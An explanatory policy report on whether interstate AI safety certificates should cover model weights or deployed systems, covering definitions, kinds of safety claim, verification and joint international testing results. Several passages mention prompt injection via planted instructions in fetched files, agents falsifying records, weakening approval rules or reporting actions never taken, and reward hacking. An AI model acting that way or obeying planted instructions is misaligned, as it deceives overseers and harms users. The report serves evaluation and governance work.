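# Certifying AI model weights or the deployed AI system: what an interstate safety certificate should cover

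## Weights, deployed systems and safety certificates

A safety certificate is a formal statement by a regulator or other body with authority that a named product meets a stated safety requirement. It becomes an interstate certificate when one state issues it and another, the relying state, accepts it in place of some or all of its own testing. An artificial intelligence (AI) product consists of a large file of numbers, called the model weights, and the instructions, software and connections to other computers that a company adds to it. The drafter of a certificate has to decide early whether it covers the weights or the working product, because evidence about the weights does not automatically hold for the product.

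### From a file of numbers to a working product

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works by predicting text. Software splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and runs those numbers through a long, fixed series of calculations to score every token that could come next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the learned numbers in those calculations. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over very large amounts of text until the predictions improve. Later rounds of training push the outputs towards useful answers and refusals of harmful requests. The architecture specifies which numbers are combined and in what order. Together, the weights and architecture determine the scores for a given input.

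Weights are well suited to certification because they stay the same until somebody changes them, and anyone who has the file can compute its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if even one number in the file does. But the weights do nothing until people add a configuration, which has several parts.

Sampling settings govern how the software picks the next token from the scores. The best-known setting is temperature, T. If token i has score z_i, the software picks it with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T). In a simplified case with only two possible continuations, a refusal with score 4 and a harmful answer with score 0, the harmful answer comes up about 1.8% of the time at T = 1. With the same weights, it comes up about 12% of the time at T = 2 and about 0.03% at T = 0.5.

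The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places before the user's input. An online shop might use it to limit the assistant to questions about orders and to state that refunds end after 30 days. The model processes these instructions as text, in the same way as the customer's message, so they influence the output but do not guarantee that it will follow them.

Tools are functions in other software that the model's output can trigger, such as a web search, an order lookup or a bank transfer. The model only produces text. When tools are available, some of that text contains a tool's name and inputs in an agreed format, and the surrounding program carries out the request.

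A retrieval corpus is a store of documents, such as the shop's returns policy and product manuals. A search step finds passages that resemble the customer's question and adds them to the model's input, so the answers can change whenever an employee edits a document. Outsiders can sometimes add text too. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI agents in office settings, cites earlier research in which attackers planted instructions in content that a system later fetched and acted on.

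Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. If the shop trains the model further on a few thousand old customer conversations, the result is a new file. Some methods instead leave the original file as it is and store the changes in a small add-on called an adapter, which the software applies whenever the model runs.

The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the program that calls the model repeatedly. It sends the input, looks in the output for a tool request, checks the request against its rules, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the output marks the task as done or a limit stops it. Some scaffolds also keep notes between sessions. Safeguards around the model and scaffold include filters on inputs and outputs, spending limits, required human approval for certain actions, and monitored logs.

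Suppose the shop uses one set of weights in two products. The chatbot has a system prompt and the returns policy but no tools. If it wrongly tells a customer that she will get a refund on a lamp she bought 50 days ago, an employee has to write an apology. The refund agent has a payment tool and a scaffold that executes requests, so the same mistake sends the money. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) draws a similar contrast between a customer-service chatbot that may make up a refund policy and a more autonomous system that may process the wrong refund or report an action it never took. Configuration can also make a system safer. If the scaffold refuses automatic refunds above 20 dollars, no single mistaken refund can cost the shop more than that, whatever the weights produce.

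### Carry-over, and why no test is quite bare

Some notation helps here. Let W stand for the weights with their architecture and C for the configuration. A deployed system is then the pair

S = (W, C).

A new system prompt replaces C with C′, and fine-tuning replaces W with W′. Bisconti and colleagues use a similar notation, S = (M, H, E), for model, harness and environment. The environment is the stateful world the system acts on, such as files, databases and websites. The operator chooses some of that environment, such as the retrieval corpus, and that part belongs in C. Customers and the open web do not, and a certificate can only describe how the testers simulated them.

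A bare-model test sends prompts to the model directly, with no tools and little or no added instruction. Let r be the rate of some event, say the share of test conversations in which the output grants a refund against the shop's policy, and let C₀ be the thin configuration of the bare test. Carry-over is then a matter of the difference

r(W, C) − r(W, C₀).

If the bare test finds 2% and the refund agent shows 9%, the difference is 7 percentage points and the bare result carries over badly. A difference near zero means it carries over well, at least for that event. Reports of the difference should also give both rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one point but a tenfold increase.

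C₀ is never empty, because someone has to choose a temperature, a maximum answer length and the formatting that separates the user's text from the model's. Testers who access a model through a developer's online service, without having the weights, may also be testing filters and instructions that the developer has added but not described. A published score for "the model" is therefore always a score for (W, C₀), and another laboratory using a different C₀ can get a different score from the same weights without either laboratory having made an error.

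The event must also be possible in both settings. A test of the bare model, for example, cannot record a wrong payment because the model alone has no way to make one. Bisconti and colleagues treat harmful text and harmful action as related but separate things to measure. An agent can give a reassuring reply while weakening an approval rule or falsifying a training record, or produce alarming text without changing anything. They also warn that some systems rarely do harm because they rarely manage to do anything, so a rate of unsafe outcomes means little without a measure of how well the same system handles harmless tasks.

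### How laws and standards define "model" and "system"

Existing law may not give a drafter a clear line between W and C. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues searched for definitions in March 2026. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of the 43 describe a model only through its relation to a system.

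Most of the official definitions descend from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The line runs through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to the international standards body ISO, the US standards institute NIST and the European Union's AI Act. In the OECD's 2019 documents, a model was a representation of the world outside the system, and a separate element, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD merged the two, partly for simplicity, and called the result the AI model. Its diagram now put the model where the logic had been, but its text still described a representation of the outside world. By 2024 a single OECD memorandum described a model as a component of a system, a representation, an input-output function, a simulator of the environment and a rule for choosing actions.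 Sun and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to technical change. The word "model" suited programs that held an explicit representation of their surroundings, but it fits today's language models poorly because it is hard to say what they are models of.

This was acceptable for the OECD, because its definitions are not binding and deliberately leave liability aside. It is harder for the EU to accept, because its law builds on the OECD's wording and gives makers of models and makers of systems different duties. Regulators have already run into the problem. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the personal data may already have affected the weights. A Shanghai court convicted the two developers of an app called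 AlienChat of producing obscene material, and attributed the fault to the system they had built rather than the underlying model.

Sun and colleagues propose a short test for separating the model from the rest of the system. A component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. The architecture is also included because the parameters cannot run without it. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration that connects the parts.

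| Element | Where Sun and colleagues put it | In S = (W, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Model | W |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Model | W |
| Temperature | Outside the model, as a setting | C |
| System prompt | Outside the model | C |
| Retrieval corpus | System | C |
| Filter with fixed rules | System | C |
| Filter with trained parameters | Model in some cases | C |

The last row is hard to classify. Many filters are small trained models, so they could count as "model" under the test, but the same paper's discussion of regulation treats output filters as parts of the system. The second classification is more useful for a certificate, because such a filter runs separately from W and an operator can switch it off without changing W.

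Companies' own usage does not settle the matter either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. A certificate that only names a commercial model could therefore cover W alone or W with much of C. Sun and colleagues recommend that providers write down in advance where they draw the boundary of their model, and a certificate could require this.

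### Who issues a certificate and who relies on it

An interstate safety certificate involves four parties. The developer trains the weights and gives access for testing. The issuing state, or a laboratory it authorises, runs or supervises the tests and signs the certificate. The operator, which may be a different company in a different country, builds the deployed system. The relying state allows that system into its market, hospitals or banks on the basis of the foreign certificate.

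A certificate differs from a safety case, though it may rest on one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit, and its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify international AI agreements describes a safety case as a structured and well-evidenced argument that a particular application of AI is safe. It notes that the airline, oil and gas, and medical device industries commonly require one. The developer usually makes the argument, and the certificate records that somebody else has accepted it. Because a safety case in this sense is about an application, it is closer to an assessment of the deployed system than of the weights alone. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) supports involving an outside party, holding that developers' reports on their own systems do not replace external oversight.

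The relying state also needs to know whether the system now running is the one the issuer tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list three difficulties when one country evaluates another's model: confirming that it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having evaluations that work. For the first two, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both parties have approved and keep the data inside hidden. Such hardware could show that the weights and code in use match those tested. However, they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and they call the science of evaluation immature.

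Matching the weights still leaves most of C unchecked. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what actions it took. Such records would let a relying state see whether an operator had, for example, added a payment tool after certification.

### Interstate practice in late 2026

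The most prominent arrangement between states is a channel for reporting incidents. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a way for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. Statements from both sides on 26 September confirmed the channel and a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement.

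ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a channel for "SI incidents" (SI is the Trump administration's "super intelligence"), but China's State Council as announcing a channel for "AI incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

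A certificate is supposed to work before something goes wrong and an incident channel works afterwards, but they share a difficulty because one set of weights may run in thousands of products. If an alert names only the model, its recipient cannot tell whether the fault lies in W, which would affect all of those products, or in one operator's C.

Bessent came closer to certification on 10 November, when The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Under such an exchange, each state would still rely on its own tests. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent described an AI agreement on human involvement in military decisions and did not mention certificates, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions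 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no treaty under which one state certifies an AI model and another must accept the result. Government institutes, including Singapore's and Korea's, have jointly tested models and agents, but joint testing is not certification. The research literature treats such agreements as future possibilities. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) analyses potential agreements and argues that their political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell if others comply. It concludes that many of them appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment.

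The latest contribution came on 24 November 2026 from the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation over AI safety. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims, and discuss ways of checking them through oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight would include inspections and staff interviews, proof would include cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure would include security features in chips and data centres. They describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity and call for more research and testing with public authorities and industry. The choice between certifying weights and certifying the system arises when a goal is turned into a claim. Nobody can test the goal "AI should not move people's money without permission" as it stands. A checkable version would give the hash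 of the weights, list the tools, prompt and spending limit, and state how many unauthorised payments occurred in how many trials.

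## Choosing what the certificate claims and which unit the claim needs

Once officials have a goal that a laboratory can check, they have to decide what kind of statement the certificate will make about it. People use the word "safe" to make at least four different kinds of statement.

A capability claim is about what the weights can do, for example that no added tools or instructions could get them to carry out a complete cyberattack. A tendency claim is about how often a system does something under stated conditions, for example that the shop's refund agent pays out against policy in fewer than 1% of conversations. A safeguard claim is that the system's protections hold when people try to get past them. A harm claim is that a particular use of the system does little damage.

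One product can meet some of these and fail others. A model with strong hacking skills may sit behind filters that no tester has beaten. A chatbot that often misstates the refund policy may do little harm because an employee reads every reply before it goes out.

Different professions also start from different claims. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety. They observe that work on large language models is mostly upstream, meaning that researchers ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, without specifying an application. A medical regulator who reads an upstream certificate as a downstream one will think it covers far more than it does.

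### Capability claims cover every configuration

Let score(W, C) be the result that weights W get on some dangerous task, say the share of steps in a simulated attack that the system completes, when somebody runs them in configuration C. A criminal or a hostile state will choose whichever configuration works best, so the capability of the weights is roughly the highest score that any affordable configuration gets:

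Cap(W) = max over C of score(W, C).

A certificate that the weights lack the capability claims that Cap(W) is below some threshold τ. The claim is false if any team finds a configuration that scores τ or more. If a laboratory tries 60 configurations and all of them score below τ, the best score gives only a lower bound on Cap(W), but the certificate needs an upper bound.

Suppose 1% of the configurations a capable attacker might try would work. A laboratory that tries 60 at random has a 55% chance of finding none that works. Attackers who together try 200 have an 87% chance of finding at least one. After 60 failures, the laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 5% of such configurations work. Real testers do better than random search because they improve their set-up as they go, but attackers do that too.

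The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the same asymmetry between states. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it may have to produce a large amount of evidence of several kinds.

The maximum, Cap(W), can also rise after the test, because people keep inventing scaffolds and prompting methods, and a better scaffold can raise a score a good deal. A capability certificate therefore needs an expiry date even if the hash of the weights stays the same.

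The computing budget is also part of C. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. The same weights do reliably better on many tasks when the operator allows more reasoning, so a low score on a small budget is weak evidence of how the model would score on a large one.

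C can even contain other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that is a highly autonomous agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and another that is much weaker but has that knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but a system that combined them could be dangerous.

A capability claim still belongs to the weights because the maximum is over every C, so the claim does not depend on a particular one. But testing the bare model is not enough to support it. To certify a lack of capability, a laboratory has to build strong systems around the weights, give them generous budgets, and leave a wide margin between its best score and τ. Relying states should check how hard the testers tried before they consider the score.

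### The other three claims need a configuration

A tendency claim has the form r(W, C) ≤ ρ, where ρ is the highest rate allowed. It covers one configuration, so testers can support it directly by sampling. If the refund agent makes no wrong payments in 3,000 realistic conversations, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. With two wrong payments in 1,000 conversations, the upper bound would be about 0.63%, which still satisfies a 1% limit. A single failure therefore does not refute the claim, and a long run of good behaviour supports it.

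The estimate holds only if the test conversations resemble the real ones and C does not change. A new system prompt or an extra tool produces a system that nobody has sampled. A drafter can allow for such changes by certifying a stated set of configurations and applying the limit to each one. That brings back part of the difficulty with capability claims, because the claim is then true only if the worst configuration in the set stays within the limit.

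A safeguard claim has to hold against someone who is actively searching for failures. If the attacker can only send text to a system that a company runs, C stays fixed and the attacker searches over inputs. The certificate should therefore state how much effort the protections withstood, for instance 20 skilled testers working for two weeks, because a single successful attack would disprove a claim that nobody can break them.

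An attacker who has the weights can run the model without the filter, the spending limit or the monitoring, so there is much less to certify. The only protection left is any refusal behaviour the model learned in training, and further training may remove that. For weights that anyone can download, a safeguard claim is therefore close to a capability claim.

Harm claims need the most information, because harm also depends on people and systems outside the product. A rough formula for the expected loss per day is

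H = N × r × (1 − d) × L,

where N is the number of requests, r the rate of wrong actions, d the share that somebody catches in time and L the average loss from each of the rest. Say the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day, pays wrongly in 0.2% of them, and the shop's accounts team stops half of the wrong payments. With a 20-dollar limit on refunds the shop loses at most 200 dollars a day. A bank that ran the same system with the same error rate on transfers averaging 5,000 dollars would lose 50,000. A certificate that gave only r would be equally true in both places.

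### Narayanan and Kapoor against safety in the weights, and O'Keefe's reply

In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most attempts to find safety in the weights are misdirected (Berkman Klein Center, 2024). With a few exceptions, they say, a safety question is meaningful only once someone has specified where and how people will use the model.

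Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary. It might mention a real project with an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the criminal has no reason to show it to the model. To make a model refuse such requests, developers would have to train it to refuse to write emails, which would also stop honest marketing.

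They make a similar argument about bioweapons. Much of the information is already public, the hard steps are in the laboratory, and most questions a terrorist would ask are general questions about biology. The argument also applies to disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The essay cites research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

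In each case the adversary controls the context and withholds the part that matters. Better training cannot supply the missing information, so a model tuned to refuse more often will block harmless requests and still let harmful ones through. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences must be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses.

They say their argument is mainly about misuse and think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking (when a system games the measure of success its developers set). They also accept that some outputs are bad however they are used, including sexual images of children and copied copyrighted text. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured agreed. They add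 that a ban on all nude images may still be justified, since the world would lose less from it than from a ban on emails.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, granted several of their points but rejected the general conclusion. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the context of deployment. In his view, choosing between these levels takes skill and care, and blanket statements that exclude either one are unhelpful.

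The two sides are partly answering different questions. O'Keefe writes about where to put a remedy, while Narayanan and Kapoor write about where safety can be assessed. A developer might put a remedy in the weights by removing dangerous biology papers from the training data, but a regulator might still have to test the whole system to find out whether it worked. Certificates depend mostly on where safety can be assessed, and distinguishing the four claims clarifies that disagreement quite well.

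Narayanan and Kapoor are right about harm claims, as the bank and shop examples show. They are also mostly right about safeguards against misuse, since filters, monitoring and account bans are all outside the weights. Refusals trained into the weights do prevent some misuse, which supports O'Keefe, but a certificate would have to report how well they worked inside a particular system. The case is more mixed for tendencies. Training can make a behaviour rarer in many configurations at once, so the weights carry real information, but only tests of a given agent can settle how far that information holds for it.

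Capability claims support O'Keefe's position. If no affordable configuration of W can complete a cyberattack, then no context can make W the cause of one, and the regulator has learned something about safety from the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is compatible with this. They want testers to build strong attack pipelines and give early warning of what new models make possible, rather than ask whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. Those pipelines are configurations, and building the strongest one is a search for the model's maximum capability.

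Their phishing example limits the kind of capability worth certifying. A certificate that a model "cannot help with phishing" is false for any model that writes decent emails. It is more useful to certify that a model lacks a rare and demanding skill, and to measure what the model adds to what attackers already have. Narayanan and Kapoor call this addition marginal risk. In the notation above, it is Cap(W) minus the best score that people can get without W. Work they took part in found that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in fake intimate images. The result on software flaws dates from early 2024 and is no longer reliable, because models have improved so much since then. Measurements of marginal risk also go out of date as the best alternative to W improves.

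### Certifying the developer

Some proposals focus on the company instead of defining the product it makes. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, call the model a "leaky abstraction" for the risks. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and, after an amendment, cost more than $100 million in computing. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the bill's thresholds but beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

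Another question is what counts as a new model, since developers constantly fine-tune, combine and scaffold existing ones. Requiring new paperwork for every small change would be unworkable, but requiring it only for large changes would mean defining "large" in advance for a technology that changes every few months.

Their alternative is a law that applies to developers based on their spending, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The developer would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and would report big decisions in between. No legal duty would depend on whether a release was a new model, so nobody would have to decide that.

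Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can approve products one by one because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a finished pill more dangerous. Examining the firm also covers risks that no model test would find, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

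They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience with that trick, and that very few firms could credibly claim to be at the frontier anyway. The second, which is harder to answer, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier. They admit that they have no very good solution.

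They propose a way to regulate, and applying it to certificates that cross borders would extend their proposal. A state relying on a developer certificate would learn that the company looks for problems, reports them and guards its secrets. The state would then have more reason to believe the company's evidence for any of the four claims, but the certificate would not establish any of them. It also would not cover the shop, which writes its own system prompt and adds its own payment tool.

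There is also little agreement on what such a certificate should confirm. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from a US advocacy group, states that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and international rules, found that the rules share broad duties such as risk assessment but differ on what to govern. Two states could each certify "the developer" but check different obligations.

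An American certificate issuer may emerge. According to an article in Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A foreign government would then have one body to deal with, but would have to judge how much the industry controlled that body.

### Certifying the state's regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies and AI projects to national regulators. To qualify, a state would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. Other states could refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could withhold specialised chips from those jurisdictions.

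The design follows existing bodies in aviation, shipping and finance. The International Maritime Organization, for instance, audits states but has no enforcement powers of its own, though foreign ports may detain or turn away ships from a state that falls out of compliance. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Trade restrictions would then apply to violators by default, so a state would need political will to change them rather than to impose them.

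There is some evidence that such regimes work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when the international aviation body began, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Much of that improvement must be due to better aircraft. In finance, 76% of countries complied with the international standards against money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but the paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether money laundering itself has declined.

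Certifying a national regulator establishes whose assessments other states can trust, but not what the regulator should test. Under one proposal for this approach, national regulators would license frontier models above a computing threshold, such as 10^24 operations, along with the firms that train them and the large data centres those firms use. A regulator in a certified state would therefore still have to choose between testing the weights and testing the deployed system. States that rely on the certification may also continue their own checks. In aviation, for example, a US agency assesses whether other countries meet the international standards.

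### What each unit requires a state to show

The choice of unit depends largely on who runs the weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own or rented computers, and customers use the model over the internet. The developer can filter inputs, watch for abuse and close accounts, while the customer adds the prompt and tools. With published weights, anyone who downloads the file controls the whole configuration.

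Narayanan and Kapoor see the ability to monitor as an advantage of hosting, because it is easier to spot a malicious account afterward from hundreds of its requests than to judge each request as it arrives. They noted in 2024 that developers had published almost nothing that would let outsiders judge how well this worked, so a relying state should ask for the monitoring records before giving much credit for monitoring.

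| Unit | What the issuing side has to show | Who controls the configuration | What voids the certificate | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, hosted | A hash, and deep access for testers | Developer and operator | New weights, or a method that lifts the score over the threshold | Capability |
| Weights, published | Little beyond the public file and the test methods | Anyone with the file | The same, including cheap fine-tuning that restores a skill | Capability, if testers also tried fine-tuning |
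| Deployed system | Hash, prompt, tools, documents, safeguards, test logs | Operator, with the developer if it hosts | A change to weights or configuration outside the scope | Tendency; safeguards if attackers cannot get the weights |
| System in one use | All of that, plus users, volumes, outside checks and incidents | Operator | New users, higher stakes or weaker outside checks | Harm |
| Developer | Internal procedures, security, findings on unreleased models | Developer, but only for what it runs | A lapse in procedures, or new owners who drop them | None directly; makes the developer's evidence more credible |
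| State's regulatory regime | Laws, the regulator's resources, its enforcement record | Whoever domestic law permits | Repeal, or failure to enforce | None directly; makes that state's certificates more credible |

Disclosure grows quickly as the certificate covers more, from the hash of a file to the details of a use. Certifying the state's regime instead reduces disclosure to foreigners, because the home regulator sees the details and the international body examines only the regulator. Trager and colleagues call this a "firewall". It requires the relying state to take more on trust.

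### When the configuration is the secret

A state that wants to know how a foreign system will behave can learn the most from its configuration, which may be what the other state least wants to show. A military user reveals almost nothing by disclosing the hash of the weights, especially if the weights are sold publicly. But the prompt may contain rules of engagement, the retrieval corpus may contain intelligence reports, and the tool list may show which weapons or sensors the system can reach.

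An inspector who checks that an AI system cannot fire a weapon on its own will probably learn other things about the weapon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this general problem the transparency-security tradeoff and finds it most severe for weapons. The owner can also load different software as soon as the inspector leaves. The Initiative judges that five years of serious effort could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable, but that the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons would stay limited.

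The proposal from Trager and colleagues leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. But a defence ministry can buy a civilian model and configure it in secret. The weights would then still have their civilian certificate in a setting that nobody had tested, and if the certificate made only a capability claim, it would not cover how the new system behaved.

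Partial disclosure is one option. The Oxford Martin group describes an "inference plan", a declaration of how an operator will run a model. A full plan would give the model's fingerprint, the hardware, the permitted topics, the computing budget and the rules for different kinds of user. A minimal plan would give only the fingerprint and the hardware, which is enough to show that an approved model is running but does not reveal its instructions. The group also suggests that automated checks could examine system prompts inside a data centre that both sides had verified, without either side reading the other's material. A state could instead commit to its records cryptographically now and disclose them after an agreed delay.

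*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) requires inspectors to confirm both that the declared models, data and code have the required properties and that no undeclared computing is going on. Its methods are for operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, but a single military assistant could run on far fewer. The paper also cautions that a model can verifiably score below the limit on a test that doesn't capture the policy's purpose; even perfect confidentiality would not fix that problem.

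A state can also declare limits on its systems and keep their configurations secret. It might promise that every system it builds on the certified weights will require a person to approve each use of force, and that no system will run for more than an hour without review. The certificate would then claim that the rate of some bad event stays below ρ for every configuration within those limits. The laboratory never sees the real configuration, but it has to test widely enough to vouch for the worst one allowed. Twenty optional tools alone allow about a million combinations, not counting changes to the prompt. Tighter limits would make the testing manageable but would also reveal more to a rival about how the system works.

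## Testing the same weights in different countries

Two states can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same weights, but their laboratories may still get different scores if each chooses its own C₀.

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran their first joint test. Each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta had published. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the group of government bodies behind the test, treated it as a pilot to learn how to test jointly. Its members knew that two of the three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

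| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after fixes | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, reasoning before the answer |

GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than 5 points. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two settings. One was the token limit on answers, since a low limit can cut off a long answer before the model reaches its conclusion. The other was output parsing, the code that finds the final answer in the text. If that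 code looks for "The answer is 18" and the model writes "She earns $18 a day", a correct answer may count as wrong. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's errors fell from 101 to 38 in every 1,000 questions, so the test settings had caused most of the original errors.

A gap of that size could determine whether a model gets a certificate. Suppose the two states had agreed to refuse certificates to any weights that scored above 92% on some dangerous skill, and their test had produced the same scores as this one. Singapore would have certified the model and the US would have refused.

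The gap on SQuAD 2.0 had a different cause. This benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. Its score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. If the reference is "Norman Conquest" and the model writes "Norman Conquest of 1066", P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible could therefore raise the score without any improvement in reading.

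All three SQuAD scores are correct. For a capability claim, the American score is the most informative because it is the highest. For a tendency claim, such as how often a product invents answers, the most informative score is the one from the prompt closest to the product's own, which might be the plainest prompt.

### Language as a test setting

The pilot's third benchmark covered fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the US institute had supplied its worked examples only in English. Members of the network suggested that examples in each language might help the model reason more consistently.

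The network again compared results across languages in its third joint exercise, in 2025. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how testers gave two AI agents the same tasks involving fraud or leaks of private data in English and eight other languages. Human annotators judged whether the agent had handled each task safely. One agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, and the other passed 24.4% in English and 20.5% in Farsi.

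Both agents did better in Farsi than in English, however, when an ordinary user made a harmless request and an attacker had planted instructions in a file. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi transcripts, suspected that the agents were worse at carrying out Farsi instructions, including the attacker's. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. If that is right, a state that certified a model in its own language could mistake the model's poor grasp of that language for safety, and the next version might be less safe.

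### Why the cybersecurity tests found smaller effects

The UK institute led the other half of the exercise, which deliberately varied the test settings. Testers from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, Model E and Model F, on hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. The Cybench benchmark has 40 professional-level puzzles, and the Intercode benchmark has 79 easier ones. The testers first agreed on a baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Bash commands and Python code. They then changed one setting at a time and fitted a statistical model to the results.

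Most of the changes, including rewriting the agent's prompt and removing one of its tools, had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In the prompt tests, Model E with the baseline prompt succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench.

As testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. (The list of key findings at the end of the report swaps the two models, but the detailed results consistently show the decline in Model E.) Seah and colleagues think two other sampling settings caused the difference. Top_k limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Model F ran with top_k at 64 and top_p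 at 0.95, whereas Model E had neither limit.

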